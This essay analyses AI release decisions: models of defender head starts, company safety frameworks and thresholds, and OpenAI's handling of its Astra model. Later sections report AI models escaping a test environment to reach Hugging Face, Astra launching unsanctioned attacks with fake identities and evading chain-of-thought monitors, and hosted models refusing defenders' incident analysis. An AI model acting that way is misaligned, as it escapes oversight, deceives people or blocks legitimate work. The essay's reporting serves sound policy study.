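Commey's full model also counts opportunistic misuse, the wider benefits of access, and the losses from delay and from being unable to recall an AI model. In the main example, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. It scores −1.07 on the model's welfare scale, narrowly ahead of immediate open weights with safeguards at −1.11. Controlled access scores −1.46 and open weights with hardly any safeguards −1.96. Commey capped the window at two years and warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation.

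In the main example, even removable safeguards stop 62% of opportunistic misuse, while making the model 13% less useful for defence.

Commey then varied 13 assumptions together in 2,048 combinations. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on the range of values Commey allowed for each assumption, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations and open weights with safeguards in 33.4%. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in 7.7%.

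The next table shows how often controlled access came out best as one assumption moved from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest.

| Assumption | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Speed at which adversaries find substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |

The assumptions about casual misuse and everyday benefits, which people tend to leave out of arguments about foreign spies and rival states, changed the result more than the speed of substitution did. But all the values are illustrative. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated adversaries take to find an adequate substitute, or how many people would misuse an AI model only if it were freely available. Until someone does, a developer can use the calculation to identify the question its decision depends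 on, but not to make the decision.

### Why equal access may not help defenders

In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues study the head start more closely, using an idea from research on software flaws. A person who finds a flaw can announce it immediately, which alerts attackers, or tell only the software's maker, which may then be slow to repair it. In 2008 Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu showed that it is best to keep the flaw secret until a deadline that gives the maker enough time to repair it but is close enough to make the maker hurry. The industry's usual deadline is 90 days after discovery or, according to Anthropic, about 45 days after a repair becomes available, whichever comes first.

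This kind of secrecy works only while attackers don't know about the flaw, so it protects nobody if they can easily find the flaw with an AI model. Landolt and colleagues therefore consider giving defenders early access to the model instead of early knowledge of one flaw.

In Landolt and colleagues' game, a developer decides how many weeks defenders will have its new model before anyone else does. A defender and an attacker then race over one or more flaws, and each can attempt one step a week. The attacker has to find a flaw and produce a working attack. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch (a repair to the program), test it, ship it, and then wait for users to install it, which is assumed to take nine weeks.

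To estimate each side's weekly chance of completing a step, they gave test results for several models to a panel of five AI "experts", all running on GPT-5.1. The panel estimated, for example, that an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 31% chance of finding a flaw in a given week and a 26% chance of turning it into a working attack. A step with a 31% weekly chance of success takes an average of 1/0.31 weeks, or about 3.2. Adding up the step times for a single flaw gives these averages.

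| Models in use | Attacker's time to a working attack | Defender's time to ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

When both sides move from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, each becomes much faster, but the defender loses its lead. Users still need nine weeks to install the patch, however good the model is. In the full game, attacks rise from 27% of weeks to 34%, and the defender's overall losses barely change. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place.

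If the attacker is still using Opus 4.6, the defender ships first. Withholding the new model from both sides doesn't create this advantage, because both then have equally old tools. For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the best head start in the game is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 34% of weeks to 27%. With only one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks. For each new model, Landolt and colleagues also drew 150 random sets of capabilities from the panel's range of estimates. Some head start was best in 80% to 95% of them, depending on the model.

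A developer may still choose too short a window because it bears the losses from waiting while other people get much of the protection. In the game, the 24-week window is worth 3.48 units to defenders, where one unit is the damage from a week's attack on a system nobody has patched. The developer loses 0.05 units for each week it waits, or 1.2 in total. It would accept that loss if it cared fully about defenders, but if it counted only a third of their benefit, it would value the window at 1.16 units, less than it would lose by waiting, and would choose a shorter window or none.

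Commey describes incentives that instead favor restricting access. A developer that does so keeps its subscription revenue, its users' data and its control over the products that others build on the model. It may therefore restrict access for longer than is good for society, particularly if it doesn't bear the losses of the defenders it turns away. Which incentives are stronger depends on whether the company earns more from a few vetted customers or from the general public.

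The length of the best window is less certain than the case for having one. It depends on the weekly cost of delay, which Landolt and colleagues chose without data, and on the judgement of five copies of the same AI system. Landolt and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't get the new AI model, or another like it, until the window closes. Commey's model allows for earlier access. If a competitor published an equally capable AI model in week four, the remaining 20 weeks would protect defenders far less.

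### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is an example of a well-prepared defender that benefited from early access. It had already used Opus 4.6 to find and fix 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Because of Firefox's layered defences, a high rating doesn't mean that the flaw alone would let someone take over a computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. That total includes flaws that Mozilla found by other methods and 41 that outsiders reported.

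The new model only partly explains the jump from 22 to 271. Mozilla had also built software that ran many searches at once, tested whether each suspected flaw was real and passed the results to its engineers. It developed this system with publicly available models, so it could switch to Mythos Preview as soon as it got access. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. Other organisations could prepare in the same way before they get access to a withheld model, and so waste less of any head start.

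Most open-source projects have far fewer people. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reports that the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in such projects by late May, and that Anthropic estimated 6,202 of them were high or critical in severity. Someone has to check each one before asking a maintainer to fix it. A message published by Openwall (2026), a computer security project, quotes Anthropic's count for 22 May. By then, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of those flaws, or 6%.

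Maintainers had done better with the most serious flaws, fixing 75 of the 530 (14%) that Anthropic had reported by then. An article reposted on longform.social quotes Anthropic's explanation that many maintainers were already struggling with worthless AI-written bug reports. Some had asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design fixes.

Security expert Bruce Schneier found the small number of patches strange. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on his blog Schneier on Security, he complains that Anthropic asks the public to trust its results without publishing the details. One innocent explanation for the low count is that Anthropic had announced the project only six weeks earlier, and the usual deadline for a repair is 90 days.

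Even so, the pace seems slow for a head start. If the average flaw had been with its maintainer for three weeks when 6% were patched, the average repair would take about 11 months at that pace. Commey's formula then gives an unlimited window only about a 50% chance of success if adversaries need about a year to find a substitute. This is a rough guess from one early count. Users also have to install each patch after the maintainer ships it.

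Open-source maintainers therefore seem to need help checking and repairing flaws more than they need a longer list of them. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives flaws found with AI, verifies them and passes the most urgent to government and infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures for how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

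### How soon did substitutes appear?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos Preview. According to *Firefox zero day Mozilla says Claude Mythos found 271 bugs*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 performed similarly to Mythos Preview in its cybersecurity tests, though Anthropic counts GPT-5.5 among the less capable models. On 7 May, a month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI began a limited preview of a specialised version of GPT-5.5 (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

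A rival's model is a better substitute for some users than for others. OpenAI hosts GPT-5.5 and vets people who want to use it for advanced security work, so an approved defender could get much more from it than an opportunistic attacker could. Many defenders may therefore have found a substitute before most attackers did, the reverse of the order in Commey's main example. A spy agency with stolen credentials or a good jailbreak might still have found one sooner than either group.

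Open-weight models give attackers a more complete substitute for a delayed model because no company can monitor their use. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models matched the cybersecurity performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in its 2025 tests. If the newer figure also applied to Mythos Preview, comparable open-weight models would have appeared between August and November 2026. Landolt and colleagues' 24-week window, counted from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April, would have ended on 22 September.

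A model that matches another's test score isn't always an adequate substitute for it. The institute's evidence on long, multi-step intrusions covers only a few simulated networks and is weaker than its evidence on narrow tasks. Some open models also need expensive equipment. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A government could afford that many, but a small hospital or a lone criminal probably couldn't and would have to rent access from a hosting company, if one offered it.

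### Who is left out when access is selective?

People outside a trusted-access programme can still benefit from it. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people without access to Mythos Preview. A programme that starts with browsers, operating systems and widely used open-source code can therefore protect a very large number of people through a few dozen organisations.

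It does much less for software that only one organisation uses. A county hospital may depend on an old records system that its own staff modified, and a local water company on control software whose maker has gone out of business. None of the programme's members has a reason to examine these systems, but an attacker who gets a comparable model does. Commey's model accounts for this by giving more weight to defence when many separate maintainers take part, because they know code, languages and local conditions that a central team doesn't.

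Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI argued against restricting models with cyber capabilities to a small group of approved partners. The company preferred to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes a programme with several levels, in which users get more access as they provide more evidence that they are trustworthy. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports plans to include state and local governments and smaller infrastructure companies.

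OpenAI's argument doesn't depend on its motives, though it had a commercial reason to criticise an approach its main rival had just adopted. Giving access to each additional group protects more systems but also creates more accounts that someone could steal or misuse. Vetting also favours organisations with lawyers, security staff and an existing relationship with the developer. An independent researcher or a volunteer in a country the developer knows little about may be just as trustworthy but find it harder to prove.

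Safeguards may still block the work of defenders who have access to a model. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its security team tried to use commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The models refused because the records contained real attack code, so the team had to run GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company.

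Hugging Face didn't name the providers whose models refused, and nobody has measured how often this happens. The company still supports safeguards on hosted models, but recommends that security teams keep a tested open-weight model ready for work that hosted models refuse. Commey suggests providers could also offer an emergency mode for identified responders, limited to one incident and fully logged for later review. A small organisation would need to arrange either of these before an attack, when it may not yet have anyone on staff whose job is to prepare for one.

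## How do safety frameworks decide whether a model may be released?

AI companies decide whether to release a model by following their safety frameworks rather than formulas like Commey's or Gans's. The frameworks narrow the decision to whether the model can do something extremely dangerous and, if so, whether the safeguards are good enough. Usually, the company names a dangerous ability, tests the model for it, and compares the result with a capability threshold. If the model has reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards. It then judges the residual risk and decides whether to release the model.

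### From a named danger to a decision

A capability threshold often describes both an ability and who might use it. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reaches the second if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists to develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic compares this team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, much as OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

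OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, describes how it tests whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI first gives each model tests that it can run at scale, with critical scores set in advance. A low score can show that the model hasn't reached the threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has, because the tests only approximate the real task. OpenAI therefore also looks at other evidence, such as specialists' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. When it still couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had.

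Poor testing can make a dangerous model look safe. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. The company thought the tests were unlikely to have missed much. It had also finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

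For models past the first weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain a set of protections it calls ASL-3. They include classifiers that block dangerous answers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and controls to prevent theft of the model weights.

Nobody can test these protections against every future attacker, so the company has to judge the remaining risk. Anthropic's standard requires a "strong argument" that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic presents this and its other standards as recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still expects to meet the standard for this first weapons threshold at all times, but doesn't guarantee it.

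### What each company requires

Anthropic's other two thresholds concern AI that could sabotage the organisations relying on it and AI that automates research. None of the four is about hacking, which helps explain why the company could have released or withheld Claude Mythos Preview without breaking its policy.

Anthropic's policy also contains no general ban on releasing a model that has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" when they approve a Risk Report, which covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones. These reports appear every three to six months, but Anthropic releases new models more often than that, so it promises a separate analysis when it releases one significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

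OpenAI has something closer to a rule. If the residual risk is too high, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" that reduce it enough. The governance framework sorts abilities into tiers. In cybersecurity, a model in the second tier can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. A model in the third tier can use previously unknown flaws to build working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

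OpenAI is still exploring how to handle manipulation, such as campaigns to sway an election, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It is therefore unlikely to delay a model today over the fear that led it to delay GPT-2 for nine months in 2019.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one needs a safety case before external launch. A safety case is a detailed analysis of how safeguards have made the risk manageable, and a governance body within the company reviews it. That version also extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The framework is meant to reduce risk while preserving access and innovation.

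Under Meta's 2025 framework, release depends on whether a model could help someone cause particular disasters. If it would help significantly, Meta keeps it inside the company until safeguards have reduced the risk. If it would make possible a disaster that people couldn't otherwise cause, and Meta can't prevent this, Meta stops development. Meta says it considers benefits as well as risks in these decisions.

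xAI set numerical limits on behaviour in its August 2025 framework. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for forbidden help in the company's tests, and should lie less than half the time in a test of honesty under pressure. Outsiders could check such limits easily, but a refusal rate reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got around the refusals.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (2025) |
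|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI, one for automated research | Tiers for hacking, weapons and loss of control; an exploratory one for manipulation | Critical capability levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
| Before release | A judgement that the risk is acceptable; the "strong argument" is a recommendation | Residual risk within acceptable levels | An adequate safety case |
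| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | A governance body within the company |
| Internal deployment | Covered if a model could pose significantly greater sabotage or research risks than earlier ones | Covered in some cases, such as models that might evade oversight | Covered for large-scale use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research |
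| Benefits | Risk Reports must say whether they justify the risks | No role in the governance framework's test | A general aim, with no formal test |

### How Anthropic argues that a risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 gives eight claims to support its rating of the residual risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe. These include that Anthropic's models probably can't do much in secret, that their known flaws should do little harm, and that a severe flaw affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped testing. If a model did have such a flaw, Anthropic thinks its defences would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

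Several imperfect defences can together provide good protection, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, a 10% chance that tests would miss it and a 10% chance that monitoring would fail to stop it. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. But if any model that can deceive the tests can also deceive the monitors, the chance is 1%. Anthropic lists this kind of problem among the report's limitations, since its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which may have caught mistakes but is weak evidence about whether people can trust Claude.

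The rating also depends on whether the safeguards are running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the August document disclosed an 11-month gap in the filters and downgraded Anthropic's February verdict. Anthropic's policy requires it to report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from its earlier description of them. Without such a rule, outsiders might never learn that a published argument had relied on a filter that was off.

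### How benefits enter Anthropic's decision

Each Risk Report has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under this rule, does so in about five of its roughly 100 pages. It rates all four dangers as low or very low and concludes that Anthropic's development and release of models pass "a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do good.

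Anthropic argues that as a leading developer it can put extra effort into uses such as medicine and education. It says it can also develop safety methods that are cheap enough for competitors to copy, and advise governments with more authority than an outsider. Its examples include discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, published methods for training and studying models, and its support for a California AI safety law.

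Anthropic counts only what it adds beyond the rest of the industry, so it doesn't take credit for AI as a whole. But competition among leading developers may speed up the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't settle in the report whether that is good or bad. Faster progress leaves less time to study dangerous systems or pass laws, but it may help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic calls this a meaningful caveat to its low ratings.

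These benefits come from Anthropic being a leading AI company. They may be a good reason for it to stay in business, but they have little bearing on whether it should release a particular model in February or March. Delaying Claude Opus 4.6 by a month wouldn't have ended the discounts for nonprofits or erased the published research. Users would have gone without that model's improvements for a month, and the report's case for benefits includes no estimate of how much they would have lost.

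The risks were rated so low that almost any benefit would have outweighed them. Anthropic expects the benefits to matter more to its argument if the risks rise, and writes that it doesn't see its position at the frontier as something to preserve "at all costs". The policy also requires a fuller analysis of benefits if the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own marginal risk is small.

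No framework gives a figure for the cost of delay. Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's governance framework don't include one, and neither did the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage when it chooses which dangers to prioritise, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain the omission. An estimate of what users lose from a month's delay would also be rough, but it could show whether the loss was closer to $10 million or $10 billion.

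### Why a threshold is not a cost-benefit test

Suppose two models have reached the same threshold, and delaying either for another month of safety work would lower expected harm by $0.5 billion. In that month, the first model would bring $0.1 billion of benefit by drafting letters slightly better than its predecessor, and the second would bring $2 billion by helping chemists find antibiotics. A developer that compared costs and benefits would delay the first and release the second. A developer that applied a threshold would base both decisions on whether the safeguards were good enough, regardless of the benefits.

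Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer also has to wait until the safeguards are sufficient, whether that takes two weeks or two years, and however much users lose in the meantime. If a model falls just short of the threshold, the developer may release it with few extra protections, even if it is dangerous and hardly anyone needs it.

A threshold that ignores benefits is harder to argue away. Shortly before a launch, the company can see its expected sales and knows which customers are waiting, but its estimate of the danger is a disputed guess about a rare event. If nobody can show whether the chance of a disaster is 0.1% or 1%, a manager who wants to launch can choose the lower figure. Someone who sets a threshold a year earlier doesn't know which launch it will delay. Testers can also investigate whether a model would help a novice make a known pathogen, but they can't measure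 the probability that a novice will try. Similarly, a legal alcohol limit for drivers means the police don't have to weigh how urgent each journey was.

This advantage depends on the company not changing its rules. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too strict. It has since stopped listing the exact protections that future models will need, calling such lists "overly rigid". Both reasons are sensible, but a company can more easily get the answer it wants from an argument it writes after seeing the model than from a test it chose beforehand.

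A company can also change what a threshold requires. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the first time it had to meet the standard. Anthropic's explanation, which may well be right, was that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to that danger.

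### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

A company that sets its own thresholds usually also decides whether a model has crossed them. It has a reason to conclude that a model hasn't, particularly when the evidence is unclear, because crossing a threshold may mean expensive safeguards, outside scrutiny and a later launch.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how unclear such thresholds can be. The company counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also crossed if AI improves twice as fast as it otherwise would, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Twice as fast means two years of progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms normally improve models each year as much as making them 9 times larger would, then at double the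 rate, a year's improvement would match making them about 81 times larger (9 × 9).

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold. It acknowledged that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the models' abilities had exceeded what the tests could measure, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

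On 8 July Anthropic revised the threshold. Under the new wording, the threshold isn't crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, in which each advance makes the next one come sooner. The aim is reasonable, but the change also excluded some cases in which AI was already doing much of the work.

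The August Risk Report described the situation on 15 July, a week after the revision, and put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. When figures are this close and this uncertain, a small difference in measurement can change whether a model counts as having crossed a yes-or-no threshold.

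Anthropic announced on 10 November, in a filing for its planned public share offering, that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Using forecasts also makes sense if measurements arrive late, and Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

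However, outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast because they haven't seen it. According to Zinner, the filing omits which future models Anthropic has in mind and how much acceleration it expects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern for a company worried about a race, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word and Anthropic's.

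Anthropic's announcement is evidence against the suspicion that a company will always put off such a declaration until it has no choice. But the declaration also had milder consequences than it once would have. The original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, meeting the threshold leads to more ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, systematic alignment assessments and outside review. It leads to a delay only under commitments that depend on competitors. A company has a strong reason to deny that it has crossed a threshold when the consequences are severe. Milder consequences make an honest answer easier, but they leave the threshold with little influence on the launch.

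One way to reduce this incentive is to add safeguards before it's clear whether a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI does when it can't rule that out. Anthropic did something similar when it promised to report on sabotage risk for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the research threshold. The company then gains less from concluding that a model is below the threshold. The drawback is that some models will have safeguards they don't need, and users will get refusals that make nobody safer.

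Independent judges would help too. Anthropic bars its formal outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, and it shares each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust may also request an outside review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report and recommends that it do so next time. METR's reviews were valuable, but the policy gives neither outside reviewers nor employees the power to stop a release. Anthropic needs the trust's approval only when an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to release. Otherwise the decision stays with the executives, whose company would bear the cost of waiting.

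### What California and the European Union add

Company frameworks have become a basis for legislation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but developers don't need its permission to release a model.

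The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and to proceed only if a model's risk stays within that level. They must also report their reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

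OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both sets of rules. For each model the framework covers, the company records why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning. At least every six months, it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip the update if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

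The governance framework also defines severe harm at a much lower level than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. Both documents describe the biological threshold in the same way, so the lower definition has not made that threshold easier to reach. The 50-death figure determines which harms OpenAI has to consider, but nobody can convert a biology test score into a number of deaths.

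Companies may promise less if their promises are enforceable. OpenAI presents the governance framework as meeting its legal duties, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further. Anthropic likewise handles legal requirements in separate documents and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company could therefore depart from its more ambitious policy without necessarily breaking the law, as long as it followed the legal document and didn't mislead anyone about what it was doing.

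Neither California nor the EU requires developers to estimate what would be lost by delaying a release. Their rules cover harm from developing, storing or using a model, but not harm from going without one. A model that contributed to 51 deaths in one incident would cross the legal threshold for severe harm, but 51 deaths that occurred because a company held back a useful medical model would not count.

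## What happened when a model reached OpenAI's highest threshold?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave its first "Critical" rating, the highest tier in its Preparedness Framework, to a model called Astra. Between August and November, the company slowed Astra's development, released it with some abilities restricted, cancelled the next version because of its behaviour, and then released a later version.

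The slowdown began with an accident in July. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI models other than Astra got out of their test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, as the company acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then allowed the runs to resume one by one under tighter controls. It also paused some training for two weeks.

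### From a possible rating to a release

On 6 August OpenAI concluded from early tests that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, which broadly means being able to break into well-protected systems without human help. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for a firm result, OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government of its plan to delay the release.

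Over the following weeks OpenAI tested how far Astra's abilities went. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attacks for flaws that are already public. A perfect score can mean that the answers were in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. They were all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

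Specialists then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system with strong protections, and it built complete attacks on both. Sol had not managed to build a complete attack on browsers in June. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating.

In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and two days later it launched the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra. The confirmed rating therefore delayed the release very little. Most of the extra work happened in the 25 days before the rating was confirmed, when OpenAI was acting on the possibility that Astra would receive it.

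OpenAI's case for release covered misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. On misuse, its main evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to get help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. That reduces the share of successful attempts from 41% to 8.5%, but attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Refusals are therefore most useful when the company can also spot repeated attempts. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and its monitoring now looks across a user's separate conversations.

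OpenAI based a test for unauthorised actions on the July incident. It gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and left nearby security systems open to attack, to see whether the models would attack those systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra's actions set off about half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour as Sol's.

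A clean record in a test like this is encouraging, but it can't rule out a low failure rate. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 tests without an incident, and customers will give a popular agent far more than 100 tasks. A developer that has just had an embarrassing accident is also likely to train its next model to avoid that particular accident.

Later evidence was less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes some of these attacks, including fake identities the model created to deceive software developers. The model often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. But the institute's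 Robert Kirk pointed out that the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Its monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts, and Astra's contained less evidence of misbehaviour. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra did this uninstructed, and argued that a better-behaved model would give the monitors less to catch. Even so, Astra was the more dangerous model, and monitoring, one of the two defences against unauthorised actions, was less effective on it.

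At launch, OpenAI also let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work, and it planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI admitted this restriction would also stop some agencies and businesses from using the model to repair their own systems.

### What the slowdown cost

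OpenAI published more about what it gave up by being cautious than developers usually do. Most of the figures come from two posts, *Path to Astra* and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| Cost | What OpenAI stated | Who bore it first |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | Two weeks without reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | OpenAI |
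| Larger training run held back | Restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold | OpenAI |
| Stricter security for research | "Great cost and delays"; many projects still paused on 18 August | OpenAI's researchers |
| Monitoring | Roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored | OpenAI |
| False alarms | Legitimate work sometimes slowed, paused or stopped | Users |
| Restricted hacking abilities | Advanced security work limited at first to a small group | Defenders outside that group |

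Monitoring may be the largest of these costs in the long run because it continues after the delay ends. For every $100 of computing power an agent uses, OpenAI spends about $20 more on monitoring it. If the company couldn't get more chips, it would have to run about 17% fewer agent tasks to make room for the monitoring. The $20 is an average across the work OpenAI monitors, and the amount varies widely between kinds of work. Since September, the monitored work has included every public use of Astra with tools.

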